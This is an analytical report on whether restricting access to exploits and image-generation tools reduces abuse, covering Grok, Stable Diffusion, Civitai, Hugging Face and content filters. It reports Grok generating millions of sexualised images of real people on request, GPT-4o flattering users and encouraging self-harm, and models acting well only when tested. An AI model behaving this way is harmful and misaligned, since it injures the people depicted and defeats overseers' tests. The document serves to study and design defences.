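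Anyone who had used the uncorrected data to study whether exploits lead to attacks would have found a strong but misleading correlation, because many of the recorded attacks were the exploits themselves. There is no sign that Kenna made this mistake, and it used sensor data as well as other sources. But the remaining dates in the Luxembourg database are not very reliable either. Almost two thirds record when a catalogue listed a flaw as exploited, which can be years after the attacks began. Fewer than a quarter record when a sensor first detected an attack.

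### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of the flaws.

The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the total number of flaws has grown much larger, so the number exploited has grown too. At a share of 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000, and 1,400 out of 100,000. For the number to stay at 700, the share would have had to fall to 0.7 per cent, much as it fell for the Glasswing companies when their disclosures rose.

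The 1,400 figure isn't directly comparable with the count reported for the previous year. CyberScoop reported that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1 per cent, but that count covers only flaws that were both published and exploited before the year ended. Part of the more than threefold difference between 422 and 1,400 therefore probably comes from how the flaws were counted, not from a rise in exploitation.

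Even a real doubling of exploited flaws would not show that easier access had caused it. Some of the flaws may be old ones that criminals had quietly used for years. When an AI system finds such a flaw and somebody adds it to the catalogue, the count of exploited flaws rises without any increase in attacks. Security firms may also be watching more closely. Or the same criminals may be spreading the same number of attacks over more flaws, in which case 1,400 exploited flaws would be no worse for victims than 700.

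If attacks have also increased, there are several possible causes. Companies are installing new kinds of software, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes AI products as a new target. Criminals may also be using AI to write exploits they never publish. The flaws that AI helped to find don't look especially dangerous so far. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same rate as for all flaws in that half-year.

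"Easier access" can mean access to a description of the flaw, to an exploit, or to a model that writes exploits. The first of these doubled in 2026. A host that stores exploits or models would share responsibility for the rise only if attackers had used those files, and a count of flaws doesn't show whether they did.

GitHub could test this better than outside researchers can. For a random half of new flaws, it could hold back ready-to-run exploits for 30 days after the patch. Popular flaws would then be about equally common in both halves, so a difference in attacks would be hard to blame on popularity. Defenders would have less code from which to write detection signatures for the delayed half, so sensors might miss more of those attacks. The researchers would therefore need to count companies that attackers had actually broken into as well as sensor alerts. Some defenders would go without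 a useful tool for a month, but GitHub would have a direct estimate of what the delay prevents, which nobody could give when participants asked for one in 2021.

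## Widening and narrowing access: what image abuse shows

Nobody has run an experiment on image generators like the one GitHub could run with exploits, but companies have abruptly changed access to these tools several times, which allows a rougher comparison of abuse before and after. Access widened when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and again when the chatbot Grok began editing photographs on the social network X in December 2025. It narrowed with a filtered version of Stable Diffusion, limits on Grok, the closure of a forum called MrDeepFakes, and Civitai's ban on models of real people. If easier access adds harm, abuse should rise when access widens and fall when it narrows, unless users go elsewhere. But other things nearly always changed in the same weeks, which makes the effect of access hard to isolate.

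### The release of Stable Diffusion

Fake sexual pictures of real people existed before AI, but making them took skill. Kamachee and colleagues write that Photoshop required time and experience, and that most image generators before 2022 produced plainly artificial pictures. Two much better generators then came out within four months of each other.

OpenAI kept the first, DALL-E 2, on its own computers. It filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI gave away the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on a loosely checked collection of web pictures that included pornography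 and some child abuse material. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its safety filter, and people soon used it to build effective tools for abuse.

Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 could both draw convincing people, so the difference in misuse must come largely from how the companies built and released them. But the models differed in both their training data and whether their weights were open, and it is unclear from this comparison how much each mattered. On its own, Stable Diffusion was useful mainly for faking celebrities. It became a threat to private people once programmers added DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new face, and *inpainting*, which redraws one part of an existing photograph. The abuse that followed resulted from the open weights, these additions, and the websites that packaged them for customers.

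Another developer might well have released a similar model a year or two later. In that case, Stability AI's release added a year or two of abuse rather than all the abuse since.

### The filtered version

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering adult content out of the model's training images. Users noticed at once, and Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who called the new version poor for celebrities, artists and explicit content, and one who said people abandoned it for that reason.

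When the researchers searched Civitai for three explicit terms, they got 128 hits for images made with version 2 and more than 179,345 for version 1. The true gap is larger, because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. A ratio of 1,400 to one looks like overwhelming evidence for filtering, but hardly anybody used version 2 for anything. The number of models that people had built from each version gives a fairer comparison:

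| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit models on Civitai | 37,075 | 186 |
| Explicit models for each non-explicit one | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Non-explicit models, worked out from the rows above | about 75,700 | about 930 |

Version 1 had 199 times as many explicit models as version 2, but it also had about 81 times as many other models. Adjusted for popularity, it attracted about 2.5 times as much explicit work. That ratio may understate the filter's effect, since some people avoided version 2 because of the filter, but it is still far below 1,400.

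The counts also don't show that abuse fell. People who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, which was free and already on many of their computers. The filter would have been more likely to reduce abuse if it had been introduced in August, when there was no unfiltered model of similar quality to go back to.

Filters can also fail. Alibaba said it had screened all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1 for explicit content, though it gave few details. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten families of open-weight video models, Wan accounted for 40 per cent of the hits in explicit communities, compared with 16 per cent in general ones.

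### What the trend figures count

People who argue that abuse has soared since 2022 usually cite a few very large percentage increases. The best known comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

As Kamachee and colleagues point out, the category covers generated abuse images but also other exploitation that involves AI, such as guides to grooming children and apps that digitally undress people. The number of reports doesn't match the number of victims or images, since one report can cover many files and several can concern the same file. The total also depends on who searches for this material. If an AI company started scanning the pictures it had collected for training and reported old abuse photographs it found, the count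 could rise by tens of thousands without anyone having generated anything. The jump came in the second full year after Stable Diffusion's release, so its timing is weak evidence of a link between the two.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse increased by 26,362 per cent between 2024 and 2025. There is no reason to doubt that the increase was real, but the percentage doesn't show the scale of the problem without the two counts behind it. A rise from 13 videos to 3,440 gives the same percentage as a rise from 1,300 to 344,000. Video generators only became good enough for realistic fakes at about this time, so the starting number was bound to be low, and almost any later number would have produced a huge percentage. The foundation can also count only the videos its analysts find.

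Figures for adults have similar problems. ActiveFence, a company that sells content moderation, found that online discussions about making sexual fakes of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The research firm Graphika found that 34 services for making such images had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That total may count a person once for each site they visited, and it does not separate people who made images from those who only looked around. Still, it is large enough to show that interest was not limited to a few enthusiasts.

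None of these figures measures injury. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an interview study of 75 people, which found that the harm of sexual image abuse extends well beyond the first distress to isolation and broken relationships. Such interviews show how severe the harm is, but they can't show how common it is. The survey in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake connected with their school comes closer to measuring that. It would be far more useful if researchers asked students the same question every year, because the answers wouldn't depend on how hard companies were searching.

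### Grok at the turn of the year

Grok belongs to xAI, the company that owns X. Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a public reply, and Grok answers in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues explain that before Grok could edit images, someone who wanted a sexual fake had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere. Once Grok could edit images, a single reply on X was enough to have the picture made and published, often from a photograph already in the thread.

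On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, had people check a selection, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced just over three million sexualised images, including images of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which works out to about 23,000 in all. At the peak, on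 8 January, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour.

The group's definition of "sexualised" included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for an edited picture of themselves, as Musk had, so the three million images were not necessarily all violations. But the *Times* found that people had targeted both well-known women and ordinary users, and one of the women replied to a picture of herself by demanding that Grok delete it.

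The jump from 311,762 to 4.4 million can't all be due to easier access. xAI had introduced the editing feature earlier in December, so people could have used it in the same way for at least part of the nine quieter days. Then, on 31 December, one of the most followed people in the world showed what it could do. Publicity and ease of use probably multiplied each other's effects, since a joke about a tool that takes an afternoon to install would not have filled X with pictures by the next morning.

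Most of the people who asked Grok for these pictures had probably not been making them elsewhere, though some might otherwise have used an undressing website. Fortune (2026) reported a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, in which Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79. Even if each of the five produced 79 an hour and all their users had moved to Grok, they would account for only 395 of the 6,700, or 6 per cent. Users of private apps could account for more, but nobody can count what those apps produce.

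This is the strongest evidence that easy access adds harm, because anyone determined to make such a picture could already do it. Stable Diffusion had been free to download for more than three years by then, and undressing websites had millions of visitors.

### After the limits on Grok

X first responded on 8 January by restricting image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for those who paid. It also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal, DW reported.

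About half the Grok images that AI Forensics collected between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10 per cent (AI Forensics, *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). The total number of images also dropped after X introduced the charge, so the number showing people in minimal clothing must have fallen even faster than the share.

AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign that xAI had installed safeguards, and it probably had. But the second sample dates from no later than the day X announced its ban on revealing edits, so the ban can't explain much of the fall. The charge may have done more, by putting off casual users and making the rest attach a payment to their requests. The fad may also have been fading on its own, and by then governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were investigating.

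Fontana and colleagues then measured what was left. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok. They could analyse roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual images of real people made on request. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

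The figures of 65, 50, 10 and 3 per cent can't be read as a single decline because they measure different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any sexualised picture, AI Forensics counted minimal clothing, and Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which someone had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and got one. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the limits, and they say they can't tell whether this kind of abuse rose or fell. Only AI Forensics measured the same thing twice, and its figure fell from half to under a tenth.

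In their data, the 1,526 images came from the 839 users who remained, and nine accounts had requested a fifth of the images, about 34 each in five weeks. We would expect this concentration if the charge had driven off curious users and left persistent ones, but the abuse may have been just as concentrated in early January.

The limits also left a large gap because they covered Grok's public account on X but not its app or website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that the images there could be far more explicit than those on X. Desmarais (2026) reported in Euronews that a think tank's mid-January analysis of Grok content found that an overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of that content may not have shown real people, since Grok also had a mode for adult content. In April,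 NBC News found dozens of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, as the campaign group NCOSE (2026) noted. Grok's website was still hosting such images of famous women in June, and they disappeared after journalists asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Nobody outside xAI knows how many users moved from the public account to the private app. Even if many did, the limits may have reduced the harm to the women they targeted. A picture that a man makes and keeps on his phone violates the woman in it, but posting it under her own message also humiliates her in front of people she knows.

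### Measuring displacement

*Displacement* is the share of blocked users who obtain the same capability elsewhere. If a host removes a tool that people would have used 10,000 times, and 70 per cent of those uses move to other sites, the removal prevents 3,000 uses.

Researchers can rarely observe the 3,000 uses that the ban prevented. They can watch the sites that people move to, but those sites also grow or shrink for other reasons. Suppose the site that receives the 7,000 displaced uses gains another 4,000 in the same month because image tools have improved. Someone watching only that site would count 11,000 extra uses, more than the host had blocked, and might conclude that the ban had backfired even though it had prevented 3,000.

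*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that after Reddit banned its forum for sexual deepfakes in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a new site that both displayed deepfakes and taught people to make them. At its peak in 2023, the site held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that an essential service provider had dropped it. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

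Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other forums: 4chan and two that they don't name, to avoid sending them visitors. They needed an estimate of how active the deepfake sections would have been if MrDeepFakes had stayed open and Congress had done nothing. For each forum, they took the sections for other kinds of pornography and found the weighted mixture whose weekly activity had best matched the deepfake section until late April. They then assumed that the match would have continued. This method is called a *synthetic control*. Over the following 23 weeks, three sections were busier than their estimates:

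| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Unnamed site B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, since users are anonymous |

Two more categories on site B, fakes and celebrities, showed no clear change. In the 4chan section, users ask strangers to make or find sexual material. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and found that 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

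They conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved activity around, but their figures suggest that something else also contributed to the growth on other sites. MrDeepFakes received 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many. It also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks (some perhaps counted twice), while only 1,880 people had ever posted on MrDeepFakes. Even if MrDeepFakes was busier than average near its end, its former users can't account for all of this growth.

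An obvious alternative explanation is that AI image and video generators improved quickly during 2025, which would have increased posting in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. On site A, activity began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the British law, the American law and the closure. The results for 4chan are also harder to interpret because the site was shut down from 14 to 25 April. With only ten boards to compare, even the most extreme result there would occur by chance one time in ten.

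The study shows that deepfakes did not visibly decrease on the remaining forums after the well-known site MrDeepFakes closed and a new federal crime was created in the same week. It can't show whether there would have been even more if the site had stayed open.

### Civitai's ban on real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper makers of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily". Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

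Users had started to prepare earlier that month, when Civitai first hinted at changes. Hundreds of them organised an archive on the chat service Discord, and somebody wrote a program to copy models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media identified the roughly 5,000 re-uploads on Hugging Face from a list of deleted models that the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had compiled. Many now had names like "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for an actress's name, but a separate website listed what each file was.

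About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months. This figure counts files, whereas displacement concerns people, so the displacement rate could be different. If the archivists rescued the most popular models first, and those had accounted for 70 per cent of downloads, up to 70 per cent of users could have found what they wanted, provided they knew about the archive. A newcomer who searched Hugging Face for a singer's name would have found nothing. The count also misses copies on other sites and on the computers of everyone who had already downloaded a model, as well as any re-uploads that 404 Media did not trace. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, stress that models can keep circulating and producing harmful content after a ban.

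Hugging Face was slow to react. More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still up. Hugging Face removed some of them in July after Transformer prompted it to, but it did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. One model that Transformer found, which made sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress, had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. It was uploaded before Civitai's ban, so the ban did not drive it there.

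In the most thorough study of copying between hosts, *Monet*, published in September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin searched eight sites and identified 23,947 image models whose pages advertised a use that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. They report that 40.76 per cent had been copied from one site to another. This is weak evidence of mass evasion, because one of the eight sites is an archive that lists models from elsewhere, and all of its 8,318 entries count as copies. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or 9 per cent, were labelled as copies. Most of these were there because a host had copied another's catalogue to enlarge its own.

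More than a third of the models infringe copyright or trademarks, for example by imitating cartoon characters, and only 935 imitate real people. More importantly, people could still obtain 997 models through the archive after Civitai had removed them, about 12 per cent of the archive's entries in the study. Here too, the number of models that disappeared permanently is unknown, because the researchers could only find those that survived.

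Wang and colleagues also noticed that a large batch of models from Civitai appeared in the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules. This shows how quickly archivists can respond to a new policy, but it doesn't show what the ban on real people achieved, because that ban came a month later. Uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Those counts probably leave out models that Civitai has since deleted, so the real fall may have been larger.

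The most useful finding for hosts is that the archive stores few or no files itself and relies mainly on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files to 424 accounts. How many people could get round Civitai's ban therefore depended heavily on what one other company did. If Hugging Face had adopted the same rule and enforced it in the same month, the archivists would have needed another free service that could store thousands of large files and let anyone download them. They might have found one, but their less committed users might not have trusted it or known how to use it.

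### The argument that the tools are already out

Kamachee and colleagues reject the conclusion many people draw from all this, that restrictions are futile. The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, as they call it, is that somebody has a copy of every popular model, just as researchers kept copies of the face datasets that Microsoft and Duke withdrew, so a host that deletes a file only inconveniences honest users.

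Their main reply is that some users are more determined than others. Someone who belongs to a deepfake forum will find another copy. But many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers, and a teenager acting on impulse may give up or have second thoughts if the first search finds nothing. They add that early releases shape what comes later. The image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion came out in March 2022, researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and its creators published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained models on the original that people still run today.

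Kamachee and colleagues cite research on piracy to show that friction works even when copies are everywhere. Anyone who really wants a pirated film can find it, but one review found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent after search results stopped linking to pirated copies. Another found that people turned to legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a person who can't find a free copy of a film can rent it, and the research mostly records people doing so. A boy who wants a nude picture of a classmate who hasn't agreed to one has no lawful way to get it, so he must either keep searching or stop. He might search longer than the film fan did, or he might be more easily put off, since he knows he is doing something shameful and a dead end gives him time to think about it.

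Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a less hopeful precedent. In 2018 two large American sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months advertisements had increased, and more people were visiting foreign sites that American law couldn't reach. But the advertisers were earning a living, which is a much stronger reason than curiosity to look for another site.

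Grok shows that there are very many casual users. A button on X produced millions more sexual fakes in nine days, which could not have happened if everyone who wanted them had already been making them with existing tools. It is harder to say how many casual users depend on a host like Civitai. Someone who downloads an adapter and a base model and installs the software to run them has already put in some effort, and may well put in a little more after a ban. Visitors to a hosted demo have put in almost none, so more of them are likely to give up if the page blocks their request or disappears. Removing one-click tools should therefore prevent more abuse per blocked user than removing files. It would stop people such as the 14-year-old who would upload a classmate's photograph on a dare but would never spend an evening looking for another site, though nobody has yet counted how many such people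 there are.

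## What a host can check, and what checking costs

A host can block a request or remove a tool only if it can identify that request or tool among millions of others. With a stored file, staff can check a name, a description and a block of numbers. With a hosted demo, the host's computers also handle every visitor's request, photograph and finished picture, so there is much more to check.

### Reading the page

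Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator could judge a model by what its uploader intends, by how people have actually misused it, or by what it could do. They compare these with the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without fault). Intent is the easiest to check, because uploaders usually describe what they made. A host has to monitor how people use a model elsewhere to judge misuse, and has to run the model to judge what it could do.

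Even a simple search by name needs someone to do it. In 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and GitHub removed copies of it after users complained. In autumn 2023 Gorwa and Veale found several copies still on GitHub, listed under the topic "deepnude". A GitHub employee could have found them by searching for that name, without any detection technology.

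Civitai had a more elaborate system that year. It sent every uploaded image to Amazon's Rekognition for tagging, and promised that a person would review new images made with any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. But it relied on uploaders to mark their models, so anyone who left a model unmarked avoided the review.

A description also can't list everything a model has learned. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, the language model Yannic Kilcher used to make GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. A model can also combine scattered facts about a person into a profile that didn't appear in the data. The host often can't see the training data, and the uploader may not know what the model has memorised.

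### Running the model

A host can learn more by loading a model, giving it a set of test requests and checking the results with another program. If each test took one minute on a graphics card, testing all 3 million models on Hugging Face would take 50,000 hours, or about two days on 1,000 cards. Hugging Face could skip most of them, since more than half have few downloads and together account for a small share of use.

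Interpreting test results is harder than paying for the computing. A general image model that can draw a naked body may be entirely lawful, and an adapter for generating pictures of a singer may produce nudity with one base model but not another. Making a picture to test for child abuse material can itself be a crime. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a language model may behave well only during tests.

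### Recognising a file that has come back

Hosts can recognise exact copies of a file with little computation by using a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Identical files always give the same hash and different files practically never do, so one host can tell another which files it has removed by sending only their hashes.

404 Media reported that users moved about 5,000 banned Civitai models to Hugging Face and gave many of them names like "Test model". Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so if Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could have blocked every unaltered copy at upload. Hugging Face's staff could also have used the public search tool that, according to Transformer, let anyone find the archived models on the site.

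But changing a single byte gives a file a completely different hash, and an archivist could write a program to do this to thousands of files. Hosts could compare a sample of the weights instead, since these would stay nearly the same after small changes, but this takes more computing. Shared lists can also spread mistakes. If one host wrongly removes a satirical model and the others block everything on its list, the uploader has to appeal to all of them. A list should therefore record why each file was removed, so that a host with different rules can ignore entries that don't apply to it.

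### GPT-4chan and the limits of gating

Gating a file is a compromise between leaving it open to everyone and removing it. Hugging Face considered several restrictions for GPT-4chan in 2022. Kilcher had already shown how people could misuse the model by connecting it to a bot that posted more than 30,000 times on 4chan before he switched it off. A graduate student tried the browser version four times with harmless tweets as input, and got a racial slur in one trial and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

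Turning off the browser version, as Clément Delangue first proposed, would have stopped people who couldn't install a language model from using this one. It would hardly have affected someone who wanted to run a bot like Kilcher's, because that person would need the model file anyway.

A gate on the download would have had a different weakness, because it would have sent applicants' contact details to the uploader, Kilcher, who described his bot as a "prank". If Hugging Face had run the gate itself, its employees would have had to decide which applicants were genuine researchers, and the company had only a small staff and no department for such work.

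Blocking the model was simpler, but a skilled person could still build the same thing, because Kilcher had made it from a public language model and a published dataset. The block stopped people without those skills, and it also took a ready supply of examples away from researchers who build toxic speech detectors.

Hugging Face later described a wider range of responses in a 2023 newsletter on ethics. If users flag a model as high risk, the company may make it less visible in feeds and in the list of trending models, gate it, disable access, or ask the uploader to make it private. Lowering its visibility is the mildest response, since it affects only people who are browsing, and a researcher with the address can still open the page. This is sensible for a model that has research value but that nobody needs to come across by accident.

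### Filters on the host's computers

Visitors to a hosted image editor can't skip its checks on requests or finished pictures, because the program runs on a server they don't control.

The simplest request filter is a list of banned words. Civitai once blocked requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested the filter, it stopped requests for nude pictures of two famous singers, but the generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities. A longer list would have helped those celebrities, but a list of names can't protect a classmate whose photograph somebody uploads.

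A *classifier*, a model trained to sort requests into categories, does not need names. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small one that estimates how likely an editing request is to sexualise the person in a photograph. It gives the request "skirt riding up the thigh" a score of 0.67 out of 1. The classifier has about 270 million weights, few enough to add little time or cost to a demo.

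To train the classifier, its developers needed examples of abusive requests. Large open-weight models refused to write any, so the developers used Grok 4.5 to write 1,000. They then used it to turn these into similar but harmless requests, so that the classifier could learn the difference. They corrected about 1,400 labels by hand.

The classifier processes only text, so it can't determine whether a photograph shows a child or an adult, or a real person at all. It was trained mainly on English, while people wrote in 33 languages when using the decoy editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin built. The classifier's results also differ significantly depending on the gender mentioned in the request, according to its model card.

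Checking the finished picture avoids the language problem. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a check that combines two existing kinds of software, one that compares the face in the visitor's photograph with the face in the result and one that detects sexual content. If the face is the same and the new picture is sexual, the tool has sexualised the person in the photograph. The check doesn't flag explicit pictures of anyone else, so it allows most artificial erotica.

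The check still can't establish consent. Its developers also acknowledge that the threshold for counting faces as a match is arbitrary, and that a nudity detector misses requests to put a clothed woman in a sexual pose. The check also can't catch fakes of celebrities made without an uploaded photograph, though the developers say a module that recognises celebrities could be added.

### Is filtering a whole platform possible?

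Hugging Face has reportedly said that it can't technically filter requests or scan results across its platform. Senator Hassan asked about this statement in her letter from the Joint Economic Committee. It is probably true if taken literally, because one Space may turn speech into text while another may send a visitor's photograph to a server that Hugging Face doesn't control.

The dangerous tools are often built in the same way, so one program can test many of them. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83 per cent of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face were built with Gradio, the library that turns a model into a web page. Other programs can operate nearly any Gradio tool in the same standard way. Bouchaud and Faddoul therefore wrote a program that finds image editors on the site and tests whether they will undress the person in a photograph. In August 2026, it found several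 that would.

No figures are given for how many Spaces the program tested or how often it was wrong, so the prototype is a demonstration and not a measure of accuracy. It also doesn't disprove Hugging Face's statement, which was about checking every request and result, because the program only tests tools. But it makes that statement much less important, because once Hugging Face knows which popular image editors undress people, it can require their developers to add a filter and pause the Spaces of those who refuse.

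Some authors would try to cheat. They could program a Space to return a harmless result for the test photograph, or change its code after it passes. Hugging Face would need to vary the photographs and repeat the test after each update. It would also have to test copies, because visitors can duplicate a public Space to their own account and edit the code.

Hugging Face could also make filters the default. It has owned Gradio since 2021, so it could include the small classifier in the standard template for image editors, switched on unless an author removes it. Most authors who publish a demo without a filter have probably never thought about one, and this would give them one without any extra work.

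A company that supplies only computing power can also refuse certain work. In May 2022 Google banned making deepfakes on Colab, its service for running code in a browser. People who tried to train models there with DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, got a warning that they might lose access. Anyone with a good graphics card could still make deepfakes at home, and it isn't known how many of those without one gave up. The ban also covered harmless face swaps, such as putting an actor's face on a stunt double.

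### Why the same filter works in one place and fails in another

The classifier's developers tested it on 971 requests, 70 of them risky and 901 safe, and report an F1 score of about 0.92. F1 combines two measures. *Recall* is the share of risky requests that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model card doesn't give precision and recall separately. If they are equal, both are 0.92, and the filter catches about 64 of the 70 risky requests and wrongly flags about 6 of the 901 safe ones, or 0.6 per cent. That fits the reported accuracy of about 99 per cent, but accuracy means little here because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 93 per cent of the time.

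Suppose the filter performs equally well on three websites that each receive 10,000 requests, but the share of risky requests differs:

| Risky requests | Caught | Safe requests wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 5,612 of 6,100 | 24 of 3,900 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 460 of 500 | 59 of 9,500 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 62 of 9,990 | 13% |

The top row matches the share of abusive submissions that the decoy editors received. On such a site, almost every flag is right, and the filter barely affects people with ordinary requests. The bottom row might describe an editor inside an office program, where hardly anyone tries to undress a colleague in an image. The filter makes the same kinds of mistakes there, but safe requests are so common that wrong flags outnumber right ones by nearly seven to one.

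The filter is tolerable even on the office site if the host responds to a flag only by refusing to make the picture, because 62 people in 10,000 have to reword a request. But if the host suspends accounts or reports users to the police, it would wrongly accuse most of the people it acted against.

Having staff check the flags would prevent this, but an office editor with a million requests a day would produce about 7,100 flags. Checking them at one minute each would take 15 people working full time.

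The real figures are also uncertain. With only 70 risky examples, the true recall could be anywhere from about 83 to 96 per cent from sampling error alone. Many of the examples came from Grok, and frustrated visitors may phrase their requests differently. Some public test requests also appeared in the training data, according to the model card. Running the filter on the 1,081 requests AI Forensics has from real people would be a much better test.

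### What survives a download

Someone who downloads an image editor can delete its filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls filters valuable to release with a model but "trivial" for users to disable. Developers also can't correct a downloaded model the way they can correct a service. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

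A safeguard survives a download only if it is in the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts a safeguard there, but further training can remove it. Developers can also keep harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An abuser then has to teach the model that material, which takes more data and work than removing a refusal.

Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons, but also one in which it had little effect on gpt-oss. The effects seem to last best when developers remove a whole field of science, and filtering seems to do little against general tendencies such as toxicity. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents.

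Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive skills that are closely tied to defensive ones. Even if filtering works, general progress might increase a new model's hacking ability more than filtering reduces it, and users could later train the model on the material its developer left out.

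A host can't filter a model's training data, because training is over by the time the model arrives on its site. It could ask developers of powerful models to state on the model's page what they filtered out and how they tested the model. Users can still go back to an older model, as many did after Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

### Who pays for mistakes

Text filters are bound to stop some legitimate work. A surgeon preparing a teaching picture might ask an editor to remove a gown so that a scar is visible, and a painter might want a nude based on a photograph of a consenting model. These requests look much like an abuser's to a filter that reads only text. People with the technical skill can install their own copy without the filter, so it mostly affects artists and doctors who relied on the demo because they couldn't program.

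Wrongly removing code can affect people who have never heard of the host. Many programs automatically fetch components from GitHub whenever their developers build a new version. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Why Section 230 reformers should start paying attention to social code platforms* warns that removing too much code could break these programs and delay security fixes.

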